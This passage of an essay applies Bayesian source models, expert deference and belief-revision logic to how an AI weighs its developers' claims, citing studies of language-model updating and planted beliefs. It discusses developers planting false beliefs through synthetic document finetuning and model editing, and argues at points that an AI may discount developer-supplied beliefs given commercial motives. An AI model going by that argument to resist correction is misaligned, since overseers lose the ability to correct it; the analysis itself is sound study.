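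The formulas also assume that the developer's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true. This assumption fails when the developer claims to be reliable. A reliable developer will say that it is reliable, but so will nearly every unreliable one. If r is 0.9 and a is 0.95, hearing this claim raises the AI's trust in the developer only to 0.905.

An AI can learn more by testing the developer on claims it can check. Bovens and Hartmann compare this to trying out an archaeological dating method on objects with dates carved into them. Suppose the AI checks two unrelated claims by the company that asserted the drug's safety in the first row, and both are right. If an unreliable company had an even chance of getting each one right, the AI's credence in the drug's safety should rise from 0.5 to 0.79, even though it has learned nothing new about the drug. If either claim had been wrong,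 the credence would have dropped back to 0.05, because in this model a reliable source never makes a mistake. That drop is much too large for a real company, which will be right about most things and wrong about some.

### Sources that tend to be wrong

The philosopher Erik Olsson developed a less rigid model with Staffan Angere, in which a source's reliability is the probability that its report is correct. A source with a reliability of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. If its reliability is below 0.5, it is usually wrong, and a listener does better to believe the opposite of what it says. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another. A buyer might take this as evidence that the first is worse.

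The listener doesn't know x, so it spreads its credence over all the possible values. Call this spread τ(x), and let E be the average value of x that it implies. Let C be the listener's credence in a claim before the source asserts it. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, give the two rules at the centre of the model:

new C = E × C / [E × C + (1 − E) × (1 − C)]

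new τ(x) = τ(x) × [x × C + (1 − x) × (1 − C)] / [E × C + (1 − E) × (1 − C)]

A listener updates its belief in a claim by Bayes' rule, using the probability that the source is right. It also updates its trust in the source, giving more weight to a possible level of reliability if a source that reliable was more likely than average to make the claim. *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson, 2014) shows that trust rises if the listener already thought the claim more likely than not, and falls if it thought the claim less likely than not, however much it trusted the source before. If the listener thinks the source is more likely to be wrong than right, hearing a claim makes the listener believe it less.

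Trusting a source less because it contradicts your beliefs seems sensible when you know you're right. Someone who tells you that the Earth is flat, for example, probably isn't a good guide to geography. But the same rule lowers your trust in the source when your own belief is a poor guess.

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (2018), by Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow, compared the strategy with other ways of estimating the quality of evidence. It used simulated agents whose knowledge was set by the programmers and whose only goal was accurate beliefs. In one set of simulations, each agent received ten reports and had no contact with other agents. Some agents adjusted their trust by Olsson's rule, while others assumed throughout that their source was right 66 percent of the time. Adjusting trust made little difference. The agents that adjusted did slightly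 worse when the source was much better than chance, and they did not solve the problem of sources that were usually wrong.

*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) found a worse side effect in later simulations, where groups of 30, 60 or 90 agents considered a single claim. Adjusting trust was again about as accurate as keeping it fixed, but it could split a group so badly that one agent was more than 99.9 percent sure the claim was true while another was just as sure it was false. This happened even among agents that never communicated, though never when those agents kept their trust fixed. Communication made the splits more common, especially in larger groups.

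The strategy can be faster. When von Sydow and colleagues gave 50 communicating agents evidence that was right 66 percent of the time, those that adjusted their trust approached the truth faster at first. The agents with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the adjusting agents had got stuck on the wrong answer. With very reliable evidence, the agents no longer split between answers, and adjusting trust was simply faster.

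An agent can get stuck disbelieving a claim even when its developer repeatedly reports that it is true. Suppose an AI begins with the same spread of trust as the simulated agents, so that E is two thirds, and has a credence of 0.05 in its developer's claim. The developer investigates the claim three separate times and each time reports that it is true. The first report raises the AI's credence to 0.095 but lowers E to 0.52. The second raises its credence to 0.104 and lowers E to 0.43. The AI now thinks the developer is wrong more often than right, so the third report lowers its credence to 0.081.

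An ideal Bayesian with the same starting point would have gone to 0.095, then 0.136, then 0.174. Olsson's rules give different results because, when applied one report at a time, they store the credence in the claim and the trust in the developer as separate numbers. The two are connected, since if the claim is true, the developer has been right three times. An AI that loses this connection lowers its trust in the developer because it doubts the claim, and then treats the lower trust as a reason to doubt the claim. ChatGPT did something similar when it treated each new report of Maduro's capture as a further sign of forgery.

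An AI that judges how reliable its developers are by whether they agree with it could become harder to correct just when it is wrong. If it believes a few misleading pages it reads early on, it will trust its developers less for contradicting those pages and then discount their corrections. Two copies of the same model could read different pages and form opposite opinions of the same company.

In the drug example, the AI was still right to lower its trust to 0.47, provided that it remembers why. Suppose a large trial later shows that the drug is safe. The developer was right about something that looked unlikely, so the AI's trust should rise to 0.95, higher than it was at the start. If the AI had recorded only the 0.47 and then counted the trial as one more successful check, its trust would rise to just 0.64.

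An AI can most safely judge how reliable its developers are on questions whose answers it can learn independently, such as whether a file has the number of rows they said it had. Where that isn't possible, it should judge them only on subjects it already knows well. In the simulations, adjusting trust helped somewhat when agents began with an accurate idea of how often the claim was true.

Vallinder and Olsson used the same model to ask whether overconfidence can ever help. They found that simulated inquirers sometimes did better by overestimating the reliability of their own inquiries, but rarely by overestimating other people's. This may not be a reason for an AI to favour its own searches, because those often lead back to what other people have been telling one another, whereas an inquiry in the model is a source outside the social network.

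### When several pages are one report

With r at 0.9 and a at 0.5, a source asserts a true claim with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.05, so its assertion multiplies the odds on the claim by 19. A credence of 0.05 is odds of 1 to 19, which is why a single report brought the AI to exactly 0.5. Three independent reports from equally reliable sources would bring it to 0.997. If all three come from websites that copied one press release, they count as one report, and the AI should stay at 0.5.

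Even a small chance of copying makes a big difference. Two independent reports would raise the AI's confidence in the claim from 0.05 to 0.95. But if there is a one in ten chance that the second page copied the first, it will repeat a false claim from the first page with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, almost three times the probability for a page known to be independent. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by only about 6.6, and the AI's confidence should end at 0.87. If the chance of copying is one in two, it should end at 0.65.

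A source that checks the matter again is different from one that repeats itself. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable instrument produces a fresh random result each time, so a second matching report from the same instrument always adds some support. In the drug example it would take the AI from 0.5 to 0.66. Two reports from one source are even better than one report each from two sources when 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than 1, which requires both trust and a to be low. If r is 0.2 and a is 0.1, two reports from one source raise a credence of 0.05 to 0.58, whereas reports from two separate sources raise it only to 0.39. An instrument that was merely guessing would seldom produce the same unlikely result twice, so the match is evidence that it works. An AI might therefore test a tool that it doesn't fully trust by running it twice. Loading the same web page twice doesn't test the page,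 because its content will be the same whether it is right or wrong.

A search may also return text that the model learned from in training. Suppose a page in the training data raised a model's credence in some claim from 0.5 to 0.95. Later the model searches the web and finds the same page. If it counts the page as new evidence, its credence rises to 0.997, though it has learned nothing. This mistake is hard to avoid, because models remember what they read better than where they read it. Checking the publication date helps a little, since a page written after the knowledge cutoff can't have been in the training data, but it may repeat older pages that were. It is often better to find out who made the original measurement. If forty articles about a drug all go back to one trial of 200 patients, the AI should count them as one trial.

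Supplied beliefs can lead to double counting too. In the drug example, h was the AI's credence *without* the developer's word. If the claim is in the system prompt, the AI can set it aside and ask what the other evidence supports. If the developer trained the claim in, the AI's credence may already include it. Suppose training took the AI from 0.5 to 0.95 and its search brought it back down to 0.5. If the AI then reasons that its developers believe the claim and are usually right, it may go back up to 0.95, and it will have counted their word twice. Similarly, if a developer trains the AI on ten thousand articles it wrote asserting one claim, the AI should count them as a single assertion.

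Language models don't reliably make these allowances. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave pairs of tables to 13 models. The tables in each pair disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person. The models generally preferred a table from a government agency to one from a social media user. When two social media users each supplied a copy of the same table, all the models switched to the social media version. They also switched when the table appeared twice under one user's name, which added no evidence. But when a single copy of the table appeared under two users' names, the models still preferred the government's table.

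The models responded to the number of copies and largely ignored the number of sources, when they should have done the opposite. Repeating one user's table shifted their preferences by an average of 30 percentage points, while naming two users above one table shifted them by only 6. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original preference. Further training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, worked better on the one small model tested, reducing the effect of repetition by 78 percent. All the models had to answer without reasoning step by step, and systems that can reason first may do better.

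Sources can also depend on one another without copying. In the experiment by Madsen and colleagues, participants' trust in the first economist recovered after two more economists predicted the crash. It fell again when participants learned that all three had studied at the same school and used the same economic models. Three economists who share a faulty model will make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other.

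### What the developers would think now

Developers may also be experts whose credences the AI should adopt, rather than just sources whose claims it should weigh. In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of expert. A *database expert* deserves deference because they have more information than you, and an *analyst expert* because they are better at judging what a given piece of information supports, even if you have more information.

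Let C be the AI's credences and D the developers'. If the developers are database experts on a hypothesis H, the AI should adopt their credence:

C(H | D(H) = x) = x

If they are analyst experts and the AI has evidence E, it should adopt the credence that they would have given that evidence:

C(H | E and D(H | E) = x) = x

A local guide is a database expert for a visiting driver because the guide knows which roads have flooded. A radiologist is an analyst expert for a patient, who can supply a scan but can't interpret it. Developers are database experts on how they trained the AI, and they may be analyst experts on what a software test shows. They may be neither on kidney drugs, in which case neither formula applies and the AI should treat them as it would any other source.

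Suppose, though, that the company employs good pharmacologists, and that when it trained the model they had a credence of 0.95 that the drug was safe. A year later the AI finds a new trial in which patients developed kidney damage. The pharmacologists would judge such a result to have a probability of 0.05 if the drug is safe and 0.6 if it isn't. Their credence given the trial would then be:

0.95 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

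An AI that treats the pharmacologists as database experts and ignores the trial will keep its probability that the drug is safe at 0.95. An AI that interprets the trial itself may go too far the other way. If it wrongly thinks the result had a probability of only 0.01 if the drug is safe, it will end at 0.24. The right answer is 0.61, which uses both the pharmacologists' greater skill at interpreting trials and the AI's knowledge of a trial they hadn't seen.

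Philosophers make a similar exception when they discuss chance. If a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, it is normally reasonable to have a credence of 0.5 that it will. As J. Dmitri Gallow describes it, David Lewis's version of this rule applies only in the absence of an extraordinary kind of evidence, such as a message from the future about how the coin lands. In an AI's case, a trial that its developers hadn't seen is enough for the exception to apply.

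If the pharmacologists had already seen the trial when they settled on 0.95, their figure takes account of it and the AI should stay at 0.95. Preemption suits this case best. An AI that doesn't know whether they had seen the trial can average the two answers, which gives about 0.78 if it thinks both possibilities are equally likely. The date of a document can therefore be as useful as its contents, and developers would help their models by recording when they last checked a claim.

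The AI usually can't ask its developers what they make of a new trial, so it has to estimate D(H | E) from what they have already told it. This is almost impossible if they said only that the drug is safe. If they also said that they relied on two trials with a total of 400 patients, the AI can infer that a contrary trial with 10,000 patients would probably change their minds. It can also look at how they responded to similar evidence about other drugs.

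Asking what experts would think if they knew more can still lead the AI astray. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) examines a related rule, which tells you to adopt the opinions experts would have if they learned what their own opinions were. The rule is meant for experts who aren't sure they deserve deference, but it also allows deference to people whose opinions always favor the wrong answer. For example, advisers might have a credence of 0.2 that a drug is safe if it is safe, and 0.8 if it isn't. They satisfy the rule because they could work out the truth if they learned their own credence, but anyone who acted on their actual opinions would make the wrong choice every time.

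Dorst and colleagues propose a stricter test, which is whether you would rather use the expert's opinions than your own for any decision you might face. The test can also apply to a single subject, such as tomorrow's weather. The AI with the new trial should consider whether it would rather have the developers decide if a patient should take the drug, once they had seen the trial, than decide itself. If it would rather ask a kidney specialist, it should instead estimate the specialist's credence given the trial.

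The analyst formula applies only to people who are good at judging what evidence supports. A developer who tells the AI that the drug is safe *whatever any trial shows* doesn't meet that condition, because D(H | E) would be 0.95 whether nobody in the trial fell ill or half the patients lost their kidneys. The formula therefore doesn't require the AI to ignore the trials.

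## When may new information be rejected?

An AI that follows Bayes' rule never has to reject a report outright, because it can give a doubtful one very little weight. But some tasks require a single answer, such as filling in the name of the person who governs a country. If a new report contradicts what the AI believed, it has to choose between the report and its earlier belief. Logicians have worked on choices like this since the 1970s.

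### What accepting a claim involves

The leading theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, which raise a similar problem because repealing a rule achieves nothing if other rules still imply it.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents someone's beliefs as a *belief set*, K, which contains everything that follows logically from its members. No person or AI reasons that perfectly, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read the set as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out. A belief set can change in three ways:

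- *Expansion*, K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes enough other beliefs to avoid a contradiction.

Revision combines the other two. To accept p, remove its negation ¬p and then add p:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Contraction alone leaves the question open. Someone who stops believing that a shop is closed doesn't yet believe that it is open.

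Under AGM, an agent revises its beliefs with *minimal change*, giving up no more of them than necessary. The *success postulate* also requires the revised belief set to contain the new information, p. The agent therefore always accepts new information and has to decide only which old beliefs to give up.

Minimal change is harder to define than it sounds. AGM's version implies that if you remove a belief and later restore it, you also regain every other belief you lost with it. Suppose you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any children. If a reliable source then tells you that she had a child, AGM implies that you should again believe she had a son and a daughter, although your only source for that was the novel. An AI that has stopped trusting a web page shouldn't regain its belief in the page's details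 this way.

One solution is to use a *belief base*, a list of only the beliefs someone holds in their own right. Beliefs derived from the list disappear when they lose their support. In the Cleopatra case, the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter were on the list and came off it, and only "she had a child" is added afterwards.

### Which old belief gives way

AGM ranks beliefs by *entrenchment*, which is how much someone would lose by giving them up. When several old beliefs could go, the least entrenched go first. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their usefulness in inquiry, so that a law of nature normally outranks a single fact.

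Suppose an AI's belief base contains two beliefs:

- L: the leader is in office.
- T: if several established outlets report an event, it happened.

The AI then learns R, that several established outlets report the leader's removal. L and T together imply that R is false, because if the outlets had reported a removal, it would have happened and the leader would be gone. To accept R, the AI must give up L, T or both.

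| Entrenchment | What the AI gives up | What it then believes |
|---|---|---|
| T above L | L | The outlets reported the removal, and the leader is out of office |
| L above T | T | The outlets reported a removal that didn't happen |
| T and L equal | Both | The outlets reported the removal, which may or may not have happened |

All three results are consistent, so logic alone can't settle whether the leader is still in office. By Gärdenfors's standard, the AI should give up L, a single fact, and keep T, which supports most of what it knows about recent events. But T is too strong, since established outlets sometimes repeat one another's mistakes. If the AI found such a mistake, it would have to give up T altogether, because in AGM a belief is either in the set or out of it. The probabilistic models of sources handle this better.

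When a user showed ChatGPT reports of Maduro's capture, it kept both L and T and denied R, saying that someone had forged the reports. Whether this breaks the success postulate depends on what the new information was. ChatGPT broke it if the information was "the BBC reported the capture", but not if it was "the user has pasted something that looks like a BBC report", which ChatGPT accepted and explained in another way. An AI can nearly always accept that it has received a certain text, and then ask how the text came to exist.

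L may also have been true when the AI learned it. Logicians use "revision" for new information about an unchanged world and "update" for information that the world has changed. For example, you might know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If you then learn that there is a book, you should conclude that there is no magazine. But if you learn that someone has just *put* a book there, you shouldn't, because the magazine may have been there already. One way to handle the difference is to attach a time to every belief. "The leader was in office in August 2025" doesn't contradict "the leader was out of office in January 2026", so an AI can accept the second and keep the first, giving up only the assumption that nothing has changed since August.

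### Rules for saying no

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of AGM's basic postulates for revision, since people do find some statements too implausible to accept. Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, dropped it. In their theory, some sentences are credible and the rest aren't:

K ∘ p = K * p if p is credible

K ∘ p = K if p is not credible

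*Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic* (Booth, Fermé and colleagues, 2012) gives an everyday example. Agathe says she is having lunch with her father today, and the listener believes her. Bruno says he is having lunch with Queen Elizabeth II, and the listener's beliefs do not change.

This rule accepts or rejects a report as a whole. Suppose someone reports that Australia has a living dinosaur and also a living tree of a species from the dinosaurs' time. The dinosaur makes the whole report incredible, so the listener learns nothing about the tree, which is perfectly believable. *Selective revision* avoids this by first replacing the report p with the part worth accepting, f(p), and then revising by that:

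K ∘ p = K * f(p)

The result now depends on what f selects. *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) bases the selection on what the speaker is an expert in. Suppose a doctor examines a patient's throat and says, "You have a viral infection, and the jewel in your necklace isn't a diamond." The patient trusts the doctor to tell illness from health, but not diamonds from glass, and so treats the possibilities that the doctor can't tell apart as one. This weakens the statement to "You have a viral infection, and the jewel may or may not be a diamond," so a patient who thought the jewel was a diamond still thinks so after accepting it.

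This rule seems the best of the three for an AI's dealings with its developers. If a system prompt states that the model's training data ends in August and that a certain drug is safe, the AI can accept the date and keep its own view of the drug. But the rule has weaknesses. It treats a speaker as either fully trusted or not trusted at all on a given subject, and Booth and Hunter show that speakers sometimes have a reason to pass on misleading information. Their model also lets an agent trust its own observations completely, which is too much trust for an AI whose observations are mostly web pages.

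### If developers decide what is credible

A developer could train an AI to treat some claims as not credible, whatever their source. This protects the opposite claims. Hansson and colleagues proved that, under a few natural conditions, a set of credible sentences always corresponds to a set of *core beliefs*, and a sentence is credible exactly when it doesn't contradict them. One condition is that anything that follows from a credible sentence is also credible. So a developer who rules out "this drug harms the kidneys" has made "this drug doesn't harm the kidneys" a core belief.

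The AI might still reach the forbidden conclusion indirectly, by accepting that patients in a trial developed kidney damage and working out why. Makinson had earlier proposed a stricter rule, under which no revision may remove a core belief. This rule blocks the indirect route, but it can make the AI's other beliefs less accurate. If the AI has to accept the trial's results and can't give up its belief that the drug is safe, it must give up another belief, such as that large trials are reliable, and it will then judge every other drug less well.

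A fixed set of credible claims also goes out of date. An AI still using a set from 2012 would reject the claim about Bruno's lunch but accept that Queen Elizabeth II is having lunch with her son today, although she died in 2022. A set from 2025 might well have excluded the capture of a foreign president by US forces.

*On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle, 2021) describes agents whose range of acceptable claims can change as they learn. For example, someone who knows only that Karl is a camel with one hump or two may readily accept that he has two, and afterwards refuse to believe that he has none. Sauerwald and colleagues also drop the assumption, which Booth and colleagues made in 2012, that everything an agent already believes is credible, pointing out that some of those beliefs may have come from unreliable sources.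 This is an improvement for an AI with supplied beliefs, because a false claim shouldn't become credible just because the AI acquired it first.

Even a sensible rejection can do harm if it leaves the AI no more open to the claim than before. Under credibility-limited revision, an AI that rejects one report of a surprising event will reject the next for the same reason, even after a hundred independent reports. Other logicians have defined *improvement* operations, which make a claim more plausible without yet making it a belief, so that a later report can be accepted. Bayesian updating does this automatically, unless the claim starts with a credence of exactly 0, which no evidence can raise.

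If any supplied belief should be beyond revision, the best candidates are elementary logic and arithmetic, since an AI that gave them up could no longer assess the evidence for anything. Claims about drugs, elections or companies don't need such protection. A developer who is sure of a drug's maximum dose can make the AI hold that belief firmly enough that a persistent user can't argue it away, while still letting the AI change its mind when a regulator publishes a lower figure. An AI should even be able to revise its belief about when its training data ends, because a developer can mistype the date. A developer who wants an AI never to recommend a drug can forbid the recommendation without making any belief permanent.

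### Why revision is hard to define for a language model

Developers can also try to change a belief directly through *model editing*, in which they adjust a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, such as the name of a singer's latest album. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is belief revision and has all the same difficulties.

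When a model learns something new, it is often unclear which of its other beliefs should change. If it learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from somewhere else. The right conclusion depends on what else the model believes, so two models can rationally respond to the same evidence differently. Researchers who don't know a model's background beliefs can't easily tell whether a strange answer is a mistake. A model also shouldn't work out every consequence of everything it learns, because that would leave no time for other tasks.

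The difficulty most relevant to rejecting information is that an edit comes without a source. When "The Space Needle is in London" is edited into a model's weights, the model has no speaker to evaluate and no evidence to weigh, so it can't apply a rule like Booth and Hunter's. Hase and colleagues also point out that researchers have conflicting aims. Researchers want to be able to install any belief in a model, however absurd, if only to test their methods on hard cases, but they also want models to resist false claims from users, and perhaps even retraining by people who want to remove the models' safeguards. Until someone specifies which changes a model should accept, no one can say whether it revised its beliefs correctly.

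Hase and colleagues trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about a partly invented world in which some facts made others more likely. For example, where people studied affected their likely occupations. They judged the model's answers against those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner given the same sentences. After an edit, the model gave the new answer to the edited question essentially every time, as the success postulate requires. But when an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the model got that answer right only 1 percent of the time. One edit changed where a woman was educated to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make that change. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

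### Whether models revise consistently

Contraction is difficult for small models even when they have all the evidence. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) gave ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a simple rule: choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. The models always chose correctly at this stage. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B had priority. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score, but in cases like this the models' average accuracy fell to 46.7 percent. When the withdrawal should have changed the answer, they were right 93.1 percent of the time.

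Some of the models' written reasoning suggests that they excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the others, so they treated the loss of a reason for choosing B as a reason against B. An AI could make the same mistake with a belief its developers gave it. If it learned that they had no evidence for calling a drug safe, it might stop believing that the drug was safe even though three good trials had found no harm.

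Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised their accuracy from 46.7 to 74.5 percent. Instructions helped less. In five of the models, a prompt to review the remaining evidence improved accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across four sets of problems, counting only cases where the answer should have stayed the same. Further training on one set of problems produced much larger gains on that set, but modest and variable gains on the others.

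More capable models, and those that reason at length, seem to revise their beliefs much better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested five families of models that had only been pretrained, and found that the larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' rule more closely. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared models' credences with the exact Bayesian answers in Twenty Questions and in a simulated scientific setting. Models that answered without reasoning drifted far from the correct credences after a few pieces of evidence. Modern reasoning models stayed close to them however much evidence they received, though they typically wrote thousands of unnecessary words rechecking correct answers. The most capable models are also more consistent from one question to another. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*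 (2026), they are much less prone to lapses such as giving an event a 60 percent chance and then refusing a bet on it at 2:1 odds.

A model can draw the right conclusion from evidence and then fail to use that conclusion. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) gave seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, evidence over several turns of conversation. The larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of what would happen next. A model like this might accept that a president has lost office and still expect him to sign next month's treaties. Models can also get worse at updating during long interactions. In the repeated games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models at first updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but strayed further from it as play went on. Their updates also shrank, which would be a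 serious fault in an AI that spends days on a task and finds the decisive document at the end.

Models have something like entrenchment as well. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well a model's beliefs hold up as the information around them changes. Beliefs about where cities are were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, while beliefs about what medicines treat scored 0.71. Stability isn't the same as confidence. Among beliefs that a model held with equal confidence, the less stable ones usually moved further when a user repeatedly challenged them. This was so in 83.3 percent of the combinations of model and subject. (AI researchers also use "entrenchment" for a fault. In *Martingale Score* (2025), it means a systematic tendency to move towards what one already believes, regardless of the evidence.)

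A model can abandon even a high-ranking belief for bad reasons. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes users pressing models to abandon basic facts. Some models agreed after relatively few turns that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, at first denied that the Earth is flat but later gave in. Deeper entrenchment would have helped them resist that pressure, but it would also have made ChatGPT's mistake about Maduro even harder to correct.

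## Does learning that a belief was deliberately planted give a reason to doubt it?

Suppose an AI learns that its developers wrote ten thousand articles to convince it that a drug was safe for the kidneys. The AI has learned nothing about kidneys, so it isn't obvious that it now has a reason to doubt the drug's safety. Philosophers have faced the same question about beliefs they got from their own educations.

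### Cohen at Oxford

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it. (An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is supposed to be true because of what its words mean, and a synthetic truth, such as "some bachelors are tall", because of how the world is.) Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he accepted the distinction, in some sense, because he had gone to Oxford, and that studying there was no reason to think the distinction sound.

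Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls a factor an irrelevant influence on a belief if it affected the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. A factor can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Being born in San Francisco may have shaped someone's views on gay rights without bearing on whether those views are true, but it does bear on whether her belief about her birthplace is true. Similarly, the fact that developers wrote a claim may be irrelevant to whether a drug is safe but highly relevant to what the developers want people to think. Irrelevant influences can't all be reasons for doubt, because they are so common that hardly anyone would then be justified in believing anything.

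Ronald Dworkin thought that a belief's origin is never a reason to doubt it. In his view, people who have good reasons for a belief can "count it as a piece of luck" that their upbringing inclined them towards it. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence about their own judgment, such as the discovery that a hypnotist had made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. Dworkin accepted that consequence, but it is hard to accept in the case of an AI, because its developers can do something rather like hypnosis.

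White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes what causes a belief from what justifies it. If someone thinks Tom's baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen, the memory both causes and justifies the belief, whereas Cohen's years at Oxford only caused his belief in the analytic-synthetic distinction. White argues that worries like Cohen's are really about disagreement, and that he should be troubled because equally able people at Harvard think otherwise. White also counts hypothetical disagreement, since Cohen might know that any graduate students Harvard admitted would reject the analytic-synthetic distinction, even if it had none. Vavova answers that if a dictator brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree and everyone would still have a reason for doubt. This seems right, and it matters for AI because a million copies of a model can share a planted belief,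 and their agreement would be no evidence for it.

Miriam Schoenfield thinks that some evidence permits more than one rational response. Two scientists might rationally accept different theories if one values simplicity most and the other values explanatory power. In such cases, she argues, people generally needn't worry that they would have believed something else if they had grown up elsewhere. She makes an exception for Cohen, who may have reasoned in ways that conflict with his own standards. Her view is more helpful for questions like the morality of abortion than for the maximum dose of a painkiller, where acting on a rational but false belief could kill someone.

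### The participant who may have been primed

Vavova argues that a belief's origin matters when it is evidence of error. She imagines someone in an experiment who watches a video, then reads data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters later email the participants to say that, for half of them, the video contained subliminal cues that pushed them towards one interpretation of the data. Everyone in that half found the data compelling. The experimenters can't reveal who was in which half.

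The participant can't sensibly reply that pet therapy works, that they believe it works, and that they must therefore have been in the unprimed half. An experimenter can reasonably dismiss the thought that someone has primed *her*, because it is only a possibility, but the participant has a one in two chance of having been primed. That chance may be even higher for participants who were convinced. If, out of 100 participants, all 50 who were primed found the data compelling but only 25 of the others did, anyone who was convinced would have a two in three chance of having been primed.

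Vavova draws the *Good Independent Reason Principle* from this case. Someone who has a good independent reason to think they are mistaken about a claim must adjust their confidence in it to match, as far as they can. "Independent" means that they can't rely on the claim itself or on the arguments and evidence for it. So Cohen can't argue that Oxford taught him well because the distinction is sound. Before he chose, he thought the two schools were equally good, and his years at Oxford didn't change his mind about that. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, one school's graduates are wrong about it, and he has no independent reason to think that school isn't his. He should therefore become less confident that the distinction is sound.

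He could keep his confidence if he knew, for example, that Harvard's leading philosopher was very charismatic and Oxford's was boring, because Harvard's students would then be more likely to have followed their teacher. He could do so even if he had learned about the effects of charisma in a psychology class at Oxford, because that class has nothing to do with the disputed distinction.

Vavova rejects a stricter principle, under which people must lose confidence in a belief unless they have an independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Nobody could meet this standard for all their beliefs at once, because they would have to set everything aside and would have nothing left to judge with. She compares a friend who remarks that you might both be brains in vats with a friend who confesses that they tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in one. An AI that knows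 its developers *could* have planted any of its beliefs is in the first situation, and needn't doubt everything. If it learns that they did plant falsehoods about a certain subject, its situation is closer to the second.

### What the developer was aiming at

So if developers were trying to get a belief right, their choosing it is no evidence that it is wrong. If they took a drug's maximum dose from current medical guidelines, the AI's belief is probably more accurate than what it would have absorbed from old web pages. The training method doesn't show whether a belief is true either. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is a common way to plant false beliefs in experiments, but Anthropic also uses it to train Claude on documents that fit its constitution.

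The developer's aim in planting a belief matters more than the fact that it was planted deliberately. *When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations*, by Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, describes a *debunking argument* as having two premises. They are that some process would have produced a belief whether or not it was true, and that anyone who learns this about a belief should abandon it. For example, someone who believes that sunlight is extremely dangerous, and then discovers that they have caught a virus that makes people think so, no longer has a reason to believe it. Similarly, if a company would train its AI to call the company's own drug safe whatever the trials showed, that training gives the AI no reason to believe the drug is safe.

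An AI can abandon a planted belief without believing the opposite. If its other evidence gives the drug a 0.7 chance of being safe, its credence should return to 0.7 when it discovers the company's commercial motive. If researchers chose the claim because it was false, to study how a model handles false beliefs, its credence should be close to 0. A political motive can justify either response. A government might want a chatbot to deny a massacre whether or not it happened, but governments seldom deny massacres that nobody suspects, so the denial may be evidence that the massacre happened.

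Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that it has a commercial incentive that might affect which dispositions and traits it brings out in Claude. Although that remark is about character, the same incentive could also affect Claude's factual beliefs, such as those about a competitor's products. The incentive gives Claude much more reason to doubt those beliefs than to doubt what it learned about the boiling point of water.

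People don't always apply this kind of test well. Plunkett and colleagues asked 173 people about Michael, who learns that a certain brain region was active when he expressed a belief. Participants thought he should become less confident if a textbook linked that activity to false beliefs, and more confident if it linked the activity to true ones. But they also thought he should become more confident when the textbook said only that the region was active for beliefs on that subject. In later experiments, people took a normally functioning brain process as a sign that the belief was reliable. An AI would be wrong to reason this way about its training, because training that works exactly as intended can still result in a false belief.

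### Why researchers plant false beliefs

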